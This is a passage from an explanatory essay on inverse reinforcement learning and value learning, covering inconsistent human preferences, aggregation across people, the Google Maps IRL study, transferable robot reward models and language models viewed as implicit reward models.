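People's patience also seems to differ between money and health. In *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand* (2023), Yadee, Permsuwan and colleagues asked 1,202 people to choose between hypothetical improvements in their income or health at different times over the next 20 years. On average, they discounted future money by 6.2 per cent a year and future health by 1.3 per cent. At those rates, a benefit 20 years away keeps about 30 per cent of its value if it is money and 77 per cent if it is health. If people are less patient about money than about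 health, a machine that used one discount factor for both would be wrong about at least one of them, and even a small error in the discount factor can make what IRL infers badly wrong. But these people might be equally patient about everything and expect good health to matter more to them when they are older, in which case their reward for health depends on age and one discount factor could still be right.

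How patient someone is relative to other people seems to carry over from one kind of reward to another more than their exact discount rate does. *Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes* (Odum, Becker and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research and reports that people who discount future money steeply also discount other things steeply. *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) reports an experiment with 697 Chinese high-school students, which found a moderate correlation between how strongly they favoured immediate money and immediate food. A machine could therefore use someone's choices about money to roughly predict her choices about food, but it could not directly apply a reward function learned from the first to the second.

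Theorists can build the differences into the model. In *Pure Risk* (2026), how a person evaluates a risk depends on which area of life the possible prizes belong to. This may describe people better, but the machine then needs data from every area. If it has never observed someone taking risks with her children's education, it may learn very little about her attitude to those risks from her insurance choices.

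### When the answer depends on the question

People can also rank the same two options differently depending on whether they are choosing between them or pricing them. Suppose one lottery ticket has a 90 per cent chance of winning £10 and another has a 10 per cent chance of winning £90. Both are worth £9 on average. Many people choose the safer of two such tickets but, if they own both, ask a higher price for the riskier one. Someone might choose the first ticket over the second, then price the first at £8 and the second at £12. Her choice implies that the first ticket has higher utility, but her prices imply that the second does.

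The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these *preference reversals* in 1971. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, since both are amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than looking up a stored value, and that the way the question is asked affects the result.

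Preference reversals are harder to fit into a reward function than the choice between £10 and £15 that depended on the delay, because here the options stay exactly the same. With enough records of her choices and prices, a machine could predict both accurately. The records still wouldn't establish which ticket she prefers, and there may be no fact about this to find. Counting the prices as mistakes would be another normative assumption.

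People don't construct all of their preferences in this way. Someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years presumably knows she likes it. The problem is more serious for the unfamiliar questions that ambitious value learning has to answer, such as how much economic growth to give up to save a species.

### Would a different life give her different values?

Preferences also change over time. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the longer the gap between two measurements of risk preference, the worse the first predicted the second. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age.

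A person's values could have been very different if her life had gone another way. This is a problem for a thought experiment that some alignment researchers use to define ambitious value learning. In it, a machine with unlimited data can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and record what she does. Critics object that someone with different memories is a different person with different values. If so, the machine would be collecting the choices of thousands of people who share a body, and there is no reason to expect one utility function to describe all of them.

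Defenders can reply that the machine should start with the person as she is now, keep her real memories and vary only what happens next. Her experiences so far would then be part of who she is. But the simulated futures would also change her. Five years in a monastery might leave her with different views about money than five years on a trading floor would, and the machine would have to choose which later self's views to rely on.

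One suggestion is for the machine to learn in two stages. It would first learn how a person wants her life to go while she works out what she values. She might want safety, time to think, and people to talk to. It would then learn her full utility function only from futures that meet those conditions. This seems more reasonable than treating every possible future equally, but it assumes she might be mistaken about anything except how she wants to do her thinking. She could easily be wrong about that too. For example, she might refuse to let a machine argue with her about her values only because she doesn't know how to make such arguments safe. If she did know, she might welcome them.

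### Is a utility function the right thing to look for?

Many researchers treat the human utility function as a useful idealisation, while accepting that no real person has a perfectly consistent one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, she behaves as if she were maximising the average of some utility function. One condition is that her preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. The idealisation is useful because a machine has to choose between plans, and a consistent ranking stops it from undoing with one decision what it achieved with another.

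Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idealisation both as a description of people and as a standard they ought to meet. They argue that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that some values may be impossible to measure on one scale. Philosophers often illustrate the second point with a choice between careers. Suppose someone can't decide whether to become a musician or a lawyer. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for becoming a lawyer would settle it, but she would probably still be undecided. No pair of numbers can represent this. If the two careers have equal utility, law plus £100 must have more utility than music.

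An IRL system that assumed complete preferences would misinterpret her choices. If people like her chose each career about half the time, with or without the £100, the system might infer that £100 is worth nothing to them, even though they would all pick up £100 from the pavement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as the role of a general assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. Similarly, a good accountant doesn't need a theory of everything her client wants. This approach doesn't require a complete utility function, but someone has to run the negotiation, and the machine has less guidance when a situation falls outside its role or when two standards conflict.

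De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about learning what people value. People care about many outcomes that they never get a chance to act on. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because people want to stay healthy and scorpions threaten their health. A machine could likewise infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

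He defines the value of an outcome *o* as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much better or worse the person expects things to go, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens than if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. She values catching flu at −100 and believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so the impact of being vaccinated is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1 point, the total value of being vaccinated is 5, so she gets the vaccine. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she wouldn't get it.

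A simple IRL system might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding. It would then predict that she wants the vaccine even when she is immune, and it would learn nothing about how she feels about flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the use of utility functions, which record how much someone values an outcome but not why. Potential shaping can cause the same mistake.

De Font-Reaulx's approach should work well for outcomes that would harm almost everything a person cares about. A machine that has learned that people want to live, eat and see their families can infer that they don't want a new kind of catastrophe. The approach is less useful when two basic values conflict, because the machine still has to learn how much each matters for its own sake. The machine also needs information about what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what it should do when those beliefs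 are false, as with someone who smokes because he thinks it is harmless.

Supporters of ambitious value learning can also reply that the machine doesn't need the exact utility function, because an inferred one that gets some trade-offs slightly wrong might still lead to a very good future. This is plausible for the scorpion and the catastrophe, where almost any sensible function gives the same answer. It is harder to assess for the species or the choice of career, where there may be no correct answer to be close to.

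### Sixty people against forty

Even if each person had a stable utility function, a machine acting for many people would have to combine their utility functions, and behaviour doesn't show how to put two people's utilities on the same scale. If all of someone's utilities double, she still ranks every gamble in the same order. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the frequency of mistakes reveals the strength of a preference only relative to the temperature, which sets how random a person's choices are. Suppose Ann's preference for tea over coffee is 2 units and her temperature is 1, while Ben's preference is 20 units and his temperature is 10. Both choose tea 88 per cent of the time, so observing more of these choices wouldn't reveal that Ben cares ten times as much and chooses ten times as carelessly.

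A researcher can add a rule to fix the scale, but the data can't show which rule is right. Assuming that everyone has the same temperature treats careful people as if they had strong preferences. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 gives someone with mild preferences as much influence as someone who is desperate. Measuring utility by how much people would pay gives more weight to the rich, who can pay more for things they care about less.

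The choice of rule can reverse the result. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer policy A to policy B by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 5 units, on a scale that everyone has somehow agreed on. Average utility favours B:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If everyone always chooses the policy they prefer, 60 per cent of the recorded choices go to A. A system that fits one utility function to the pooled records infers that A is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

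If everyone makes Boltzmann mistakes at a temperature of 1, the majority choose A only 73 per cent of the time, because they barely care, and the minority almost never choose it. A then gets 44 per cent of all choices, so the pooled estimate correctly puts B first, but by only about 0.24 instead of 1.4. If everyone's temperature were below about 0.6, A would come first again. The estimated ranking therefore depends on how careless people are, which has nothing to do with which policy is better for them.

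### What a pooled utility function measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a system learns when it pools choices in this way. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing or what standard they are using. For example, pooled driving records have hidden context if drivers' preferences differ by region and the records omit each driver's region.

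They proved that a standard system for learning from comparisons ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The system gives each option one score and adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins, so the scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count.

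With two options, the Borda count picks the one that most choices favour, but with three, the result can depend on what else is in the data. Suppose we add a third policy, C, to A and B. The 60 per cent rank them A, B, C, the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
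| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Now B comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B benefits from being compared with C, which everyone thinks is worse. A researcher who chooses which options to include in the data therefore helps decide the result, even unintentionally.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or are judging by different standards, and a cautious machine could avoid options that score very badly for some people or by some standards. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't provide a common scale.

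### Snapshots and long records

A machine could avoid some of these problems by learning about each person separately, but it would need long records of each one, and most large datasets contain brief records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the drawback with election polls, which usually question different people each time. If support for Hillary Clinton rises by two percentage points after a speech, the polls can't show whether two per cent of voters switched to her or six per cent switched to her while four per cent left.

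The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose a record contains one choice from each of 10,000 people, and half of them chose the safe option. Everyone might be indifferent and have chosen at random, or half the people might always choose safety and the other half never. A second choice from each person would distinguish these cases, because about half would repeat their first choice in the first case and all would in the second. Two choices from each of 100 people are therefore more informative here than one choice from each of 10,000.

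Differences in plans also make it hard to tell whether people want different things. Steinhardt and Evans note that two people who act differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one. A student working late and a graduate on holiday might want the same things from life. Facts about people, such as their age, can help distinguish these cases, but data from a single point in time can't show whether older people are more cautious because they have aged or because they grew up in harder times.

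Following the same people for years would answer many of these questions, but it brings back the problem of changing preferences. The longer the record, the less safe it is to assume that a person's preferences were the same at the end as at the beginning.

### Learning people's values separately

Some researchers now try to represent disagreement between people explicitly. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) model each person's reward as a weighted sum of scores, one for each of several named values. Each score measures how far an action or state serves that value. The weights, called the person's *value system*, show how much each value matters to them.

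For example, suppose a motorway scores 9 for speed and 3 for comfort, and a back road scores 4 for speed and 8 for comfort. A driver who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3 gets 7.2 from the motorway and 5.2 from the back road. A driver with the opposite weights gets 4.8 from the motorway and 6.8 from the back road. The two drivers agree on the scores and differ only in how much they value speed and comfort. If a system pooled their choices, it would infer that drivers have no preference between the roads, even though each of these drivers has one.

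This division also makes better use of the data, because everyone's records can help the machine learn what makes a road fast or comfortable, and it then has to learn only a few weights for each new driver. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the method on two simulated problems, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The road problem is difficult because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the most comfortable, the machine can learn little from a driver's choices about which of the two she cares about.

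The method starts from a list of the values that matter in each setting, and it assumes that people trade them off at fixed rates. Those assumptions are easier to defend when people are choosing a route than when they are choosing how to live. Learning how much weight people give each value doesn't show how to combine those weights, which researchers in this field treat as a separate step.

People might be able to choose the rule for combining individual utility functions, but they disagree about that as well. Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen (2026) studied how people think risks to a group's health and wealth should be shared, in *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*. The largest group of participants took a utilitarian view, which considers total benefit, while others cared about how the results or the chances were distributed. When participants were asked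 again later, their answers matched their earlier ones only modestly, and how well they matched depended on the topic and the wording.

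## Have rewards learned from large behavioural datasets carried over to new places and tasks?

Most of the IRL experiments described so far used small grids and simulated people. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues trained a reward function on 110 million real trips across the worldwide road network, so that the app could recommend the routes travellers would choose for themselves. This seems to be the largest IRL study published so far. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to infer preferences from behaviour, still lists it among the field's large-scale applications.

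### Learning from 110 million trips

Each of the environment's 200 million states is a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns from one stretch to the next. The trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on during a two-week period. An average drive lasted 13 minutes and covered about 100 stretches of road. Barnes and colleagues trained on some dates and tested on others.

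IRL takes a lot of computation at this scale because the algorithm has to redo its planning each time it learns from a trip. It starts with an estimate of the reward, works out which routes people would take under that estimate, compares these with the routes they took, and adjusts the estimate. Planning takes less computation if the algorithm finds only the best route and assumes that everyone takes it, but real drivers are too inconsistent for this to work well. The alternative is to give every possible route a probability, with better routes exponentially more likely, which takes many rounds of calculation across the network.

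Barnes and colleagues' algorithm uses a computationally demanding calculation for the next few stretches of road and a simpler one for the rest of the trip. If it uses the demanding calculation for no stretches, it reduces to an older method that considers only best routes. With one stretch, it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and with an unlimited number it becomes the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. The algorithm produced the most accurate routes with ten stretches, and at that setting it trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy method.

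They suggest that ten steps worked best because drivers consider many options for the road just ahead and approximate beyond that. The evidence for this hypothesis about how drivers plan is that ten steps predicted routes slightly better, but in experiments by Shah and colleagues, the method that predicted actions best recovered the worst reward.

The study's main result is a relative gain in accuracy of 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The baseline is a hand-tuned formula that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of drives for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. For two-wheelers, which the researchers could test in only nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

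About half of the recommended routes therefore still differ from the ones people took. An exact match is a strict test, since one different turn in a hundred counts as a failure. But the worldwide gain was smaller on a more lenient measure, the overlap between the two routes, which rose from 69 to 72 per cent.

The study does support one of the original arguments for IRL. Each destination is a new task, for which a policy would need separate instructions. The same learned reward applies to every destination, so a standard search algorithm can use it to find a route to anywhere on the map. In that sense the reward carried over to new tasks, but all of those tasks were trips on the same road network in the same fortnight.

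### What the 360 million numbers contain

The final reward function has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which belong to individual links between one stretch of road and the next. The rest belong to neural networks that score roads by general features, such as travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Barnes and colleagues tested these parts separately in the nine metropolitan areas:

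| Reward | Drives matched exactly | Two-wheeler trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Neural networks using general features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate number for each link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural networks and link numbers together | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The networks alone achieved just under half of the full improvement over the hand-set penalties. The rest required the link numbers, each of which contains no information about any other road. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference by comparison. With the same kind of reward, the maximum-entropy method matched 50.1 per cent of drives.

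Some of the link rewards clearly don't express preferences. The map wrongly marked a stretch of one road in Nottingham as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is always open. The hand-set formula therefore heavily penalised the road and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the gated road, so the algorithm gave it a large positive reward, which cancelled the error.

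This is useful for navigation, but the learned reward is correct only while the map still contains the error. Suppose the false label adds a 10-minute penalty and the learned reward cancels it with an equal bonus. If someone corrects the map and keeps the reward, the app will send people up to 10 minutes out of their way to drive past an open gate.

Barnes and colleagues looked for further examples in other regions by finding the road links whose learned rewards were largest in magnitude. In Spokane, they found a large negative reward on a stretch that the map wrongly showed as drivable. In Syracuse, they found a road that is occasionally closed. In both places, the strongest apparent preferences reflected which roads people could use. Steinhardt and Evans warned of this error about available actions.

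The researchers acknowledge that their system learns some rewards that "do not reflect users' true latent preferences", because they could not remove every noisy or poor route from the data. Their cleaning may also have removed some real preferences, because they discarded trips that contained loops or were unusually long, and someone taking a scenic route could make either kind of trip.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, cautions that a platform selected these routes, so they may not reveal the preferences of the wider population. People who use a navigation app may differ from those who know the way. They also see a suggested route, and if they follow it without thinking, their trips reflect what the app recommended as well as what they like.

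### Why a reward from one region does worse in another

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions to make the computation manageable and trained a separate reward model for each, so their global reward is a collection of regional models. Accuracy fell when they tried a model outside its own region. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but other explanations fit too.

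| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes differ | Drivers in one region mind narrow roads more | People who move to a new region keep their old habits |
| The map lacks a feature | "Unpaved" means firm gravel in one region and deep mud in another | The drop shrinks when the map records more about each road |
| The reward memorises roads | The model favours a combination of features that only one popular bypass has | Accuracy also falls on local roads left out of training |

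The link numbers can't be the whole cause of the drop, because Barnes and colleagues say that rewards using only general features would also lose accuracy if they were trained in one region and used worldwide. However, a neural network can also memorise local roads through their features, as the bypass example shows.

The study can't separate these explanations. Its trips were de-identified, and the researchers report no comparison of the same drivers in two regions. They split the data by date, not by road, so the main accuracy figures don't show how well the reward works on roads missing from the training data. Unlike the learners in the maze experiments, they also couldn't choose environments that would distinguish between the explanations.

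The explanations have different implications for a general utility function. If tastes differ, no single reward fits everyone, and more data will only help researchers measure the differences more precisely. If the map lacks a feature, one reward might fit every region once researchers add it. If the models memorise roads, their success at predicting routes is weak evidence that they have learned what drivers want.

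### Rewards that mark only where the expert went

Rewards can also fail to carry over in simulations where the researchers know the goal and nobody's tastes change. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced one such failure to the maximum-entropy objective that many IRL methods use. This objective raises the reward of states the expert visited relative to states the learner's policy visits. The resulting reward is good for imitating the expert but may give no guidance elsewhere.

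They illustrated this with a task in which a point has to move to the centre of a flat area. Four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions. The maximum-entropy methods learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so a learner that started between the arms could not tell from the reward which way to go.

Szot and colleagues changed what the reward has to achieve. Their method, BC-IRL, alternates between two steps:

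1. It improves a policy by trial and error, using the current reward.
2. It compares the policy's actions with the expert's, then adjusts the reward so that the next round of learning will bring them closer.

The policy explores while it learns, so the reward has to be informative in places the expert never went. In the example, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that measures distance from the centre everywhere.

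With new starting points, policies trained on this reward ended much closer to the goal than those trained on the X-shaped ones. But a policy given three times as much training on the X-shaped reward from AIRL, a leading maximum-entropy method, nearly caught up. That reward peaked in roughly the right place, and its main fault was that it made the place hard to find. More computing can overcome this kind of fault, but if a reward peaked in the wrong place, more computing would only make a machine better at pursuing it.

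The harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations covered goals inside a cube with sides of 20 cm, and in the most difficult condition the goals lay anywhere in a cube with sides of 55 cm, about 20 times the volume. These are the success rates there:

| What the researchers transferred | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL | 76% |
| Reward from AIRL | 34% |
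| Policy from AIRL | 38% |
| Policy from behaviour cloning | 35% |

Both rewards had produced success rates of at least 96 per cent on the original range of goals, so success there didn't predict which one would transfer. The AIRL reward did no better than a copied policy, as in some of the tests by Villin and colleagues. The comparison also favours rewards, because the researchers trained a new policy on each one in the new conditions, while the copied policies got no further training.

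The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, since the arm always had to reach a point and only the starting positions and goals changed. BC-IRL shows that a better objective can make a reward carry over to new tasks of the same kind, but Szot and colleagues did not test whether a reward for reaching would help with a different task such as pouring.

### Sharing parts of a reward between tasks

An older approach allows a different reward for each task but builds all the rewards from shared parts. In *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018) give the example of a household robot that learns to load a dishwasher and later to set a table. The two tasks have different goals, but breaking a wine glass is bad in both.

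Their method represents the reward for task *t* as

θₜ = L sₜ

where θₜ is the list of weights on the features of that task. *L* is a library of reward components that all tasks share, and sₜ states how much of each component the task uses. Suppose one component describes being near a green object and another describes being near a blue one. If green is worth 4 in some task and blue is worth −7, then sₜ contains 4 and −7 for these components and 0 for the others. The system refines the library whenever it meets a new task.

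Mendez and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in each of two simulated environments. One was a grid of coloured objects, where each task gave different values to the colours. The other was a motorway, where each simulated driver preferred a certain lane and speed. As the library learned from more tasks, the inferred rewards got closer to the true ones and eventually became more accurate than rewards learned from each task separately. Learning from later tasks also improved the rewards for earlier ones.

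This is direct evidence that more tasks can improve the learned reward as well as predictions of behaviour, because the simulations supplied true rewards for comparison. But every task in an environment came from one family and recombined the same few ingredients. The simulated demonstrators planned perfectly, though their actions sometimes didn't go as intended. The system also needed demonstrations of each new task to learn how much of each component to use.

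*Meta-IRL* trains a system on many tasks so that it can quickly adapt its reward to a new one. Szot and colleagues note that these methods also require demonstrations of the new task. They reduce the data each task needs, but ambitious value learning requires a reward for tasks nobody has demonstrated.

### Robots that attempt unseen tasks

In 2026, several teams published reward functions that can score robots on tasks absent from the training data. A person states the goal in words, such as "pull the drawer out", and a neural network scores a video of the robot's attempt. These systems are not IRL in the strict sense, because they don't infer the goal from someone's choices. The network has to learn what success looks like for a given instruction, not what people would want if they gave none.

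In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such networks on about 45,000 examples, scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). None of the task descriptions in the test set appeared in training, although both sets came from the same collections of robot videos. The larger network's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, but by 1.39 points for one two-armed robot.

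The researchers then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two unseen tasks. They ran 20 trials for each result:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

A reward learned from other tasks therefore got the robot much of the way to the level it reached with a human judge. The training data needed failures as well as good demonstrations. Most robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the smaller network's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, even though the data still included real failures from one type of robot. This matters for IRL because it usually learns from demonstrations by skilled people, which also contain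 few failures.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Its training included predicting which of two attempts was better and how far an attempt had progressed, defined for successful attempts as the fraction of the video that had passed. The test videos came from three institutions and showed new scenes and six kinds of body, three of them absent from the training data.

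The researchers checked whether scores rose steadily during successful attempts and whether the final scores correctly ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Training | Scores rise during successes | Attempts in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
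| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

On the first measure alone, the three versions looked equally good. Robometer's scores also worked for training a real robot, raising its success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent using RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. All of these tasks involved handling objects, so they were broadly similar to the training tasks.

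In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how many seconds remain until a task is finished. Timestamps provide most of the information needed for this training, so the researchers could use more than 7,000 hours of video without asking anyone to judge it. The network scored 0.70 for ranking attempts correctly on the Robometer test. The tasks were new, but all involved handling objects.

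The time left to finish a task is only a rough guide to what people want from a robot. Someone might prefer a robot that takes ten seconds longer but puts her glasses down gently, and a score based only on the time left would penalise the delay.

Later tests found that a system can follow the progress of an attempt and still misjudge whether the task is done. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. The test cases included robots that made the right movements without moving the object, put it in the wrong place, or succeeded and then undid their work. The best systems' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores depended more on how far the attempt had run than on whether the task was done at that point. No system gave a warning when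 the camera had missed the view needed to judge the result.

The survey also cites an experiment on a real robot in which learned reward functions gave high scores to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected. People who give an instruction to move a cup don't usually mention safety, because they take it for granted, as they do courtesy to the neighbours in Amin and colleagues' parking example. A general utility function would have to include these unstated concerns, and a high success rate on new instructions doesn't show that a reward function has learned them.

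## Do language models and reward models contain a general model of human preferences?

The robot systems learned from videos what success at a task looks like. Text records far more of human life, and Russell's archive of books and films was the most ambitious source of data for IRL. *Language models* are neural networks that learn from much of that archive. Developers first *pretrain* them to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in web pages, books, code and conversations. Many developers then train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs by predicting how much people will prefer them, and use its scores to adjust the language model. This second stage is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

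If predicting human text amounts to inferring why people wrote it, then by training language models, developers have already run IRL on a far larger scale than the Google Maps study, and on almost every subject people write about.

### Next-token prediction as IRL

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that the two are mathematically the same. They treat writing as an environment in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics simply add that token to the end of the text. A language model gives every possible token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

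P(token | text) ∝ exp( score / temperature )

This is the Boltzmann rule with scores in place of Q-values. Li and colleagues use an IRL method that finds the Q-values that make the recorded choices most probable under this rule. Pretraining does the same with scores and recorded tokens, so a trained model's scores also solve the IRL problem.

These are *soft* Q-values, which include the small bonus for varied choices in the entropy-regularised model. Each covers the reward for a token and for everything that follows it. To find the reward for the token alone, the method subtracts the value of the text that the token leads to:

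r(text, token) = Q(text, token) − V(text + token)

V(text) = temperature × ln Σ exp( Q(text, token) / temperature )

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Reinforcement learning uses this relationship, the Bellman equation, to build Q-values from rewards, and here it runs backwards. Over a whole reply, all the V terms cancel except the first:

reward of reply = temperature × ln P(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

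Given two replies to the same prompt, the language model is more likely to write the one with the higher reward.

Suppose 80 per cent of the replies to "Would you like some tea?" in the training text accept, half with "Yes please" and half with "Yes thanks", and the other 20 per cent are "No thanks". With the temperature at 1 and V(prompt) left out, each acceptance has a reward of ln 0.4, or −0.92, and the refusal has a reward of ln 0.2, or −1.61. Accepting has the higher reward, which seems right. But if the acceptances are split equally among eight wordings, each has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of −2.30. "No thanks" then has the highest reward, so a machine maximising the reward would turn down tea that 80 per cent of people want.

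This happens because the formula treats every string of words as a separate option, as if people chose among nine replies with some random noise. Someone who first decides whether she wants tea and then picks a phrase has a different planner. The proof is correct, but its result depends on the planner it assumes, as in the commuter example.

### What the recovered reward can do

The ambiguity from potential shaping also remains. Adding 10 to every score after the word "Yes" doesn't change what the model writes, but the formula now gives 10 points less for writing "Yes" and 10 points more for the next word. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives a similar result for models trained on chosen examples, notes that the reward is unique only up to shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes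 recovering the reward directly from a model's scores, but this requires a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

Li and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of a writer's policy would not reveal her true reward. They prove the weaker result that if a model's probabilities are close to the writer's, the reward derived from the model gives nearly the right preference between two replies to the same prompt. This reward can't compare prompts, because V(prompt) is one of the numbers that shaping leaves undetermined. It might therefore help a machine choose a reply to bad news, but it can't show whether the writer would have preferred good news.

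They tested the method on RM-Bench, a set of pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Source of the score | Chat | Safety | Maths | Code | Hardest pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.7 | 91.2 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| The same model, asked to verify each answer | 60.1 | 86.4 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
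| Skywork, a trained reward model | 69.5 | 95.7 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

Matching a trained reward model without new preference data is impressive. But Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had already trained this version to give answers that raters like, so the test doesn't show that Qwen learned the preferences from predicting human text alone.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a mathematical language model further on the reward recovered from the model itself, and its average score on five sets of maths problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. Their explanation is that a model copying human text makes small errors that accumulate as the text gets longer. They prove that the model's shortfall relative to the human writer could grow with the square of the text's length, but that after training on the recovered reward it grows at most in proportion to the length. The proof only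 limits how far the model falls short of the human writer, so it is no reason to expect the model to do better than people. Li and colleagues also show that repeating the procedure brings no further improvement, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward that would be recovered from it.

A later test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), gave less favourable results. Zhou and Li wrote four replies to each question in different styles, then a prompt for each reply that made it the only suitable one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. With the same Qwen model, the recovered reward ranked 61.3 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 66.8 per cent for asking the model to verify the answer. The best of the 24 reward models tested picked the right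 reply out of four 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why rewards based on probabilities generalise poorly. The researchers trained pairs of reward models on the same preference data. In each pair, one model calculated its reward from the language model's probabilities, while the other used a separate scoring layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the text. The probability-based models relied more on the exact words. Raising their reward for one reply could leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, and they did worse than the other models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies. They did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to maths or code.

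The same paper reports an encouraging result for ambitious value learning. A reward model learned to recognise correct solutions to a route-finding puzzle with 99.3 per cent accuracy, although the language model it was built on could not produce any. A machine can therefore learn to judge results it can't achieve itself. But the training data labelled each solution as right or wrong, and nobody can supply such labels for proposals on how best to run a city.

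### Do varied topics count as varied tasks?

The two-environment theorems require the same reward under different dynamics. Writing has only one set of dynamics, because the next token always goes at the end of the text, whatever the subject. A recipe and a resignation letter are two starting points in the same environment. The state is the whole text so far, so the two never pass through the same state, and their rewards can be completely unrelated. A neural network will usually find connections between them, but it can fit the data without explaining both by the same motives.

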